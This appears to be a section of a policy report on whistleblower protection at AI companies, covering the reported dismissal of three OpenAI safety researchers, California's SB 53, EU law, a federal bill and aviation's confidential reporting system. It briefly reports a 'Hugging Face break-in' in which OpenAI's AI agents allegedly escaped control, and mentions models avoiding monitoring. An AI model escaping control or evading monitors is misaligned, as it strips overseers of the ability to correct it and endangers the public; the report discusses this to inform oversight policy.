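Also in July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up any reward for reporting the company and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule forbids companies, including private ones, to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing staff waive such rewards. The SEC doesn't seem to have announced any action against OpenAI.

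The SEC rule would help an employee who thought OpenAI had misled its investors about a danger, but not one who thought the company had honestly underestimated it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable by monitors. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

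OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a later statement, it referred to "a thorough investigation" and "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

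The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). According to the letter, Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts while it was developing them "in real time". Balesni had told his managers what he was doing, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. The letter also says that Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

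The two sides disagree most directly about METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In its reply to Fortune, OpenAI neither linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident nor denied a link. It said the dismissals were not about speaking out, which is compatible with Korbak's account because a company can object to how someone shared information without objecting to their opinions.

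Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, likewise reported both accounts but could not settle which was right. OpenAI has not made public the rules it thinks each person broke, when it wrote them, or what information went to whom. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking details of a model's design to The Information, a technology news site. They also mention a rumour that they shared a memo meant for the board, and say nobody at OpenAI asked them about it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information but had not pressed the company on safety. If those employees kept their jobs, the stated reason would look like a pretext.

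None of the three accused OpenAI of publishing a lower risk estimate than it believed, so the dismissals are not evidence of shading. They are relevant because two of the three had been giving information to outsiders who could check the company's claims.

The timing made the dismissals look worse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that two days before they became public, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. But in the same week OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, so its leaders were evidently taking some warnings seriously.

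OpenAI had faced similar accusations. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only sent outside researchers a brainstorming document for comment, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for giving the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings to the board led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They add that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

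#### How a dismissal can silence other people

Employees who stay have to guess why their colleagues lost their jobs. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in shares that she will lose if she leaves, and she puts the chance that raising a concern will get her dismissed at 1%. Her expected loss from raising it is $20,000. After three colleagues lose their jobs, she isn't sure that they were punished for being outspoken, but she raises her estimate to 5%. Her expected loss is now $100,000, even if OpenAI had a good reason for dismissing them.

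The effect on the company depends on how many people know about a problem. If ten people know and each has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If fear cuts each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that anyone reports falls to 40%. If only two people know the estimate is wrong, it falls from 51% to about 10%. For example, only two people might know that a manager changed "moderate" to "low" in a summary.

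Vague rules make people even more cautious, because those who don't know what is allowed will avoid some things that are. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. The company could do this without discussing their case, even if privacy and legal advice prevent it from commenting on that. They also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but they are not neutral, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remained.

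### What ordinary whistleblower law leaves out

The United States has no single whistleblower law. A federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's also covers reports of dangers to public health and safety.

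An employee who thinks a risk estimate is wrong may have no illegal conduct to report. Suppose a researcher concludes that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and her manager tells the chief executive that the risk is low. The manager may have broken no law, whether he lied or honestly judged the evidence differently. If the researcher reported her estimate to a regulator and was fired for it, she might have no legal claim.

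Selling shares to the public closes part of this gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public. An employee with good reason to think the company was hiding a much higher internal estimate from investors could report it to the SEC. However, they would need to show that the hidden figure would matter to shareholders, which is hardest for the risk of extinction.

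### California's SB 53

The most important new law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which came into force on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

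SB 53 bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believes an unreasonably optimistic estimate could still break the law by stating it. Because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it could also apply to selective emphasis.

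The ban makes some shaded estimates illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an older California law already protected any employee who reports a breach of law to the government. An employee with good reason to think their company's public risk report is misleading can now use that protection. The ban is less likely to help a researcher whose manager softened her figure when privately briefing his boss, because a court might not treat what he said as a statement by the company.

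Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Customers never see this risk, but an employee who worked on the original assessment could notice if the summary understated it. The public can't make the same comparison, because SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law. Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

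#### Whom it protects

SB 53 gives extra protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. They can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.

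Large developers must give these employees a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company. Anyone who uses it should get monthly updates on the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, which bypasses managers who might soften the reports. Officers or directors accused of wrongdoing don't receive the reports about themselves.

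If a covered employee sues for retaliation, they must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Judges deciding whether to grant temporary relief, such as reinstatement, must also consider the effect on other employees who might want to speak up.

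Several groups get less protection or none:

- Covered employees may be a large share of the staff or only a few people on the safety team, because the definition is unclear. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified.
- Contractors, who often do safety testing, are not covered, and neither are outside evaluators such as METR.
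- Nobody gets explicit protection for going to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or a model escaping control. LawAI worries that employees will hesitate to report because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk meets this test. It also points out that the law doesn't stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters, and that identifying them would be easy if only a few people could use the channel.

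The OpenAI dismissals show how much legal protection depends on whom an employee tells. Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety, so all three may well have been covered employees under SB 53. If so, the law would protect what they told their managers about a catastrophic danger. It doesn't protect what Korbak told METR, which is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, or what Balesni discussed with other companies. Their letter does not claim that OpenAI broke SB 53.

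#### Penalties and use

A large developer that makes a misleading statement can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but only the attorney general can sue for it. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a small sum for such a company, though the whistleblower can also sue for damages. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think the protections are too weak as written but that the state could make up for this in how it interprets them.

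It is too early to know whether staff are using the law. The attorney general must publish anonymized information about their reports every year, but the first release is not due until January 2027. The number of companies covered is also uncertain. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The law's computing-power threshold is a crude guide to danger, since a company might build a dangerous model while staying below it.

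California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its AI agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and leaders ignored them, the assurances may have been knowingly misleading. If everyone missed them, the assurances were wrong but could have been sincere. A trial could bring out internal messages that would show which happened.

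### Europe and Congress

The European Union protects more people than California does. From August 2026, its AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's report. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

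To be protected under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee's report must concern a breach of the rules, which can include conduct that defeats their purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could argue that a badly shaded assessment breaches it. According to METR (2026), both the European and the Californian rules include whistleblower protection. But a researcher employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on European law against an American employer. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025 and doesn't appear to have published how many people have used it.

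The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. One sign of a healthy risk culture, according to the code, is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A company that follows the code would collect some of the evidence now missing about whether staff are afraid to speak up.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would set no minimum number of deaths and require only a reasonable belief in the danger, and companies could not force employees to settle disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

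Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen Grassley's bill, use the Hugging Face break-in as a test case. An employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a government body might have had no protection under existing law, but would probably have had it under the bill. Someone who thought that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade might find it harder to show that the danger was specific.

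The bill had not passed by August 2026. In September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Their letter still listed whistleblower protection among measures that "deserve Congress's attention", but not among the minimum safeguards they demanded.

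### Aviation's confidential reports

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report hazards and mistakes. Many didn't trust the FAA, because it could also fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. Experienced aviation staff read them and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the reporter,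 send warnings about urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database.

People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation but won't impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot sent the report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have had another in the previous five years. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It applies only to the FAA's penalties, so reporters depend on confidentiality to protect them from their employers.

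NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received about two million in total. The volume suggests that aviation workers trust the system, although some may report mainly to get the immunity. It doesn't show that the reports made flying safer. American airlines have had far fewer fatal accidents since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved. The number of reports also doesn't measure how often mistakes happen, since pilots choose what to report.

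There is better evidence that protection makes people report more. In 2001, Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg, who worked there. Nearly all of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since they can't have started making 65 times as many mistakes.

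An AI version of aviation's immunity could encourage researchers to report their own mistakes, such as a flawed test or a filter they forgot to switch on. The software studies found that people were less willing to report problems they thought were their own fault, and immunity would address that reluctance. It would do less for someone reporting a boss, because aviation's immunity covers the reporter's own mistakes.

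Confidentiality would also be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without a name could come from any of them. If five people attended the meeting where a manager lowered an estimate, removing the reporter's name still leaves only five possible sources. An outside body could hold such reports until it had several from different companies and then publish the pattern, but that would be too slow for a model due for release next week.

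### Secrets, security and frank debate

AI companies have good reasons to limit what their staff tell outsiders. A description of how a model avoids monitoring could help someone misuse it, and details of a training method could help a competitor build a dangerous model sooner. An employee who is sure the public needs to know may not be able to judge these harms. Employees can also be wrong about the risk itself, and better-informed colleagues may have already examined and rejected a researcher's frightening estimate.

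Leaks can damage safety work too. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit models that are hard to monitor. OpenAI justified dismissing the three researchers by saying that its work required "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. The two sides agree that leaks are harmful but disagree about whether the researchers did anything comparable to leaking.

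Fear of leaks can make estimates less honest. A researcher who expects a rough guess of 20% to appear in a newspaper or a shareholder's lawsuit may write "some risk" instead. Managers may hold the important discussions in person and keep no notes. Investigators would then lack the private records they need to prove shading, and leaders would not get an honest number.

These arguments are stronger against leaks to the press than against reports to a regulator or a company's own directors. Someone can tell the attorney general that a risk report is misleading without revealing anything to a competitor. SB 53 keeps whistleblowers' reports out of public records and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Companies also remain free to discipline people for conduct unrelated to their reports.

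Evaluators working inside a company could be another safe audience, since they already see confidential material. OpenAI and Anthropic could promise in their agreements with METR that no employee will suffer for answering its questions truthfully, and require staff to mark information that METR must not publish. An employee in Korbak's position would then know before a conversation what he could say. The company could still dismiss someone who sent its secrets to a rival.
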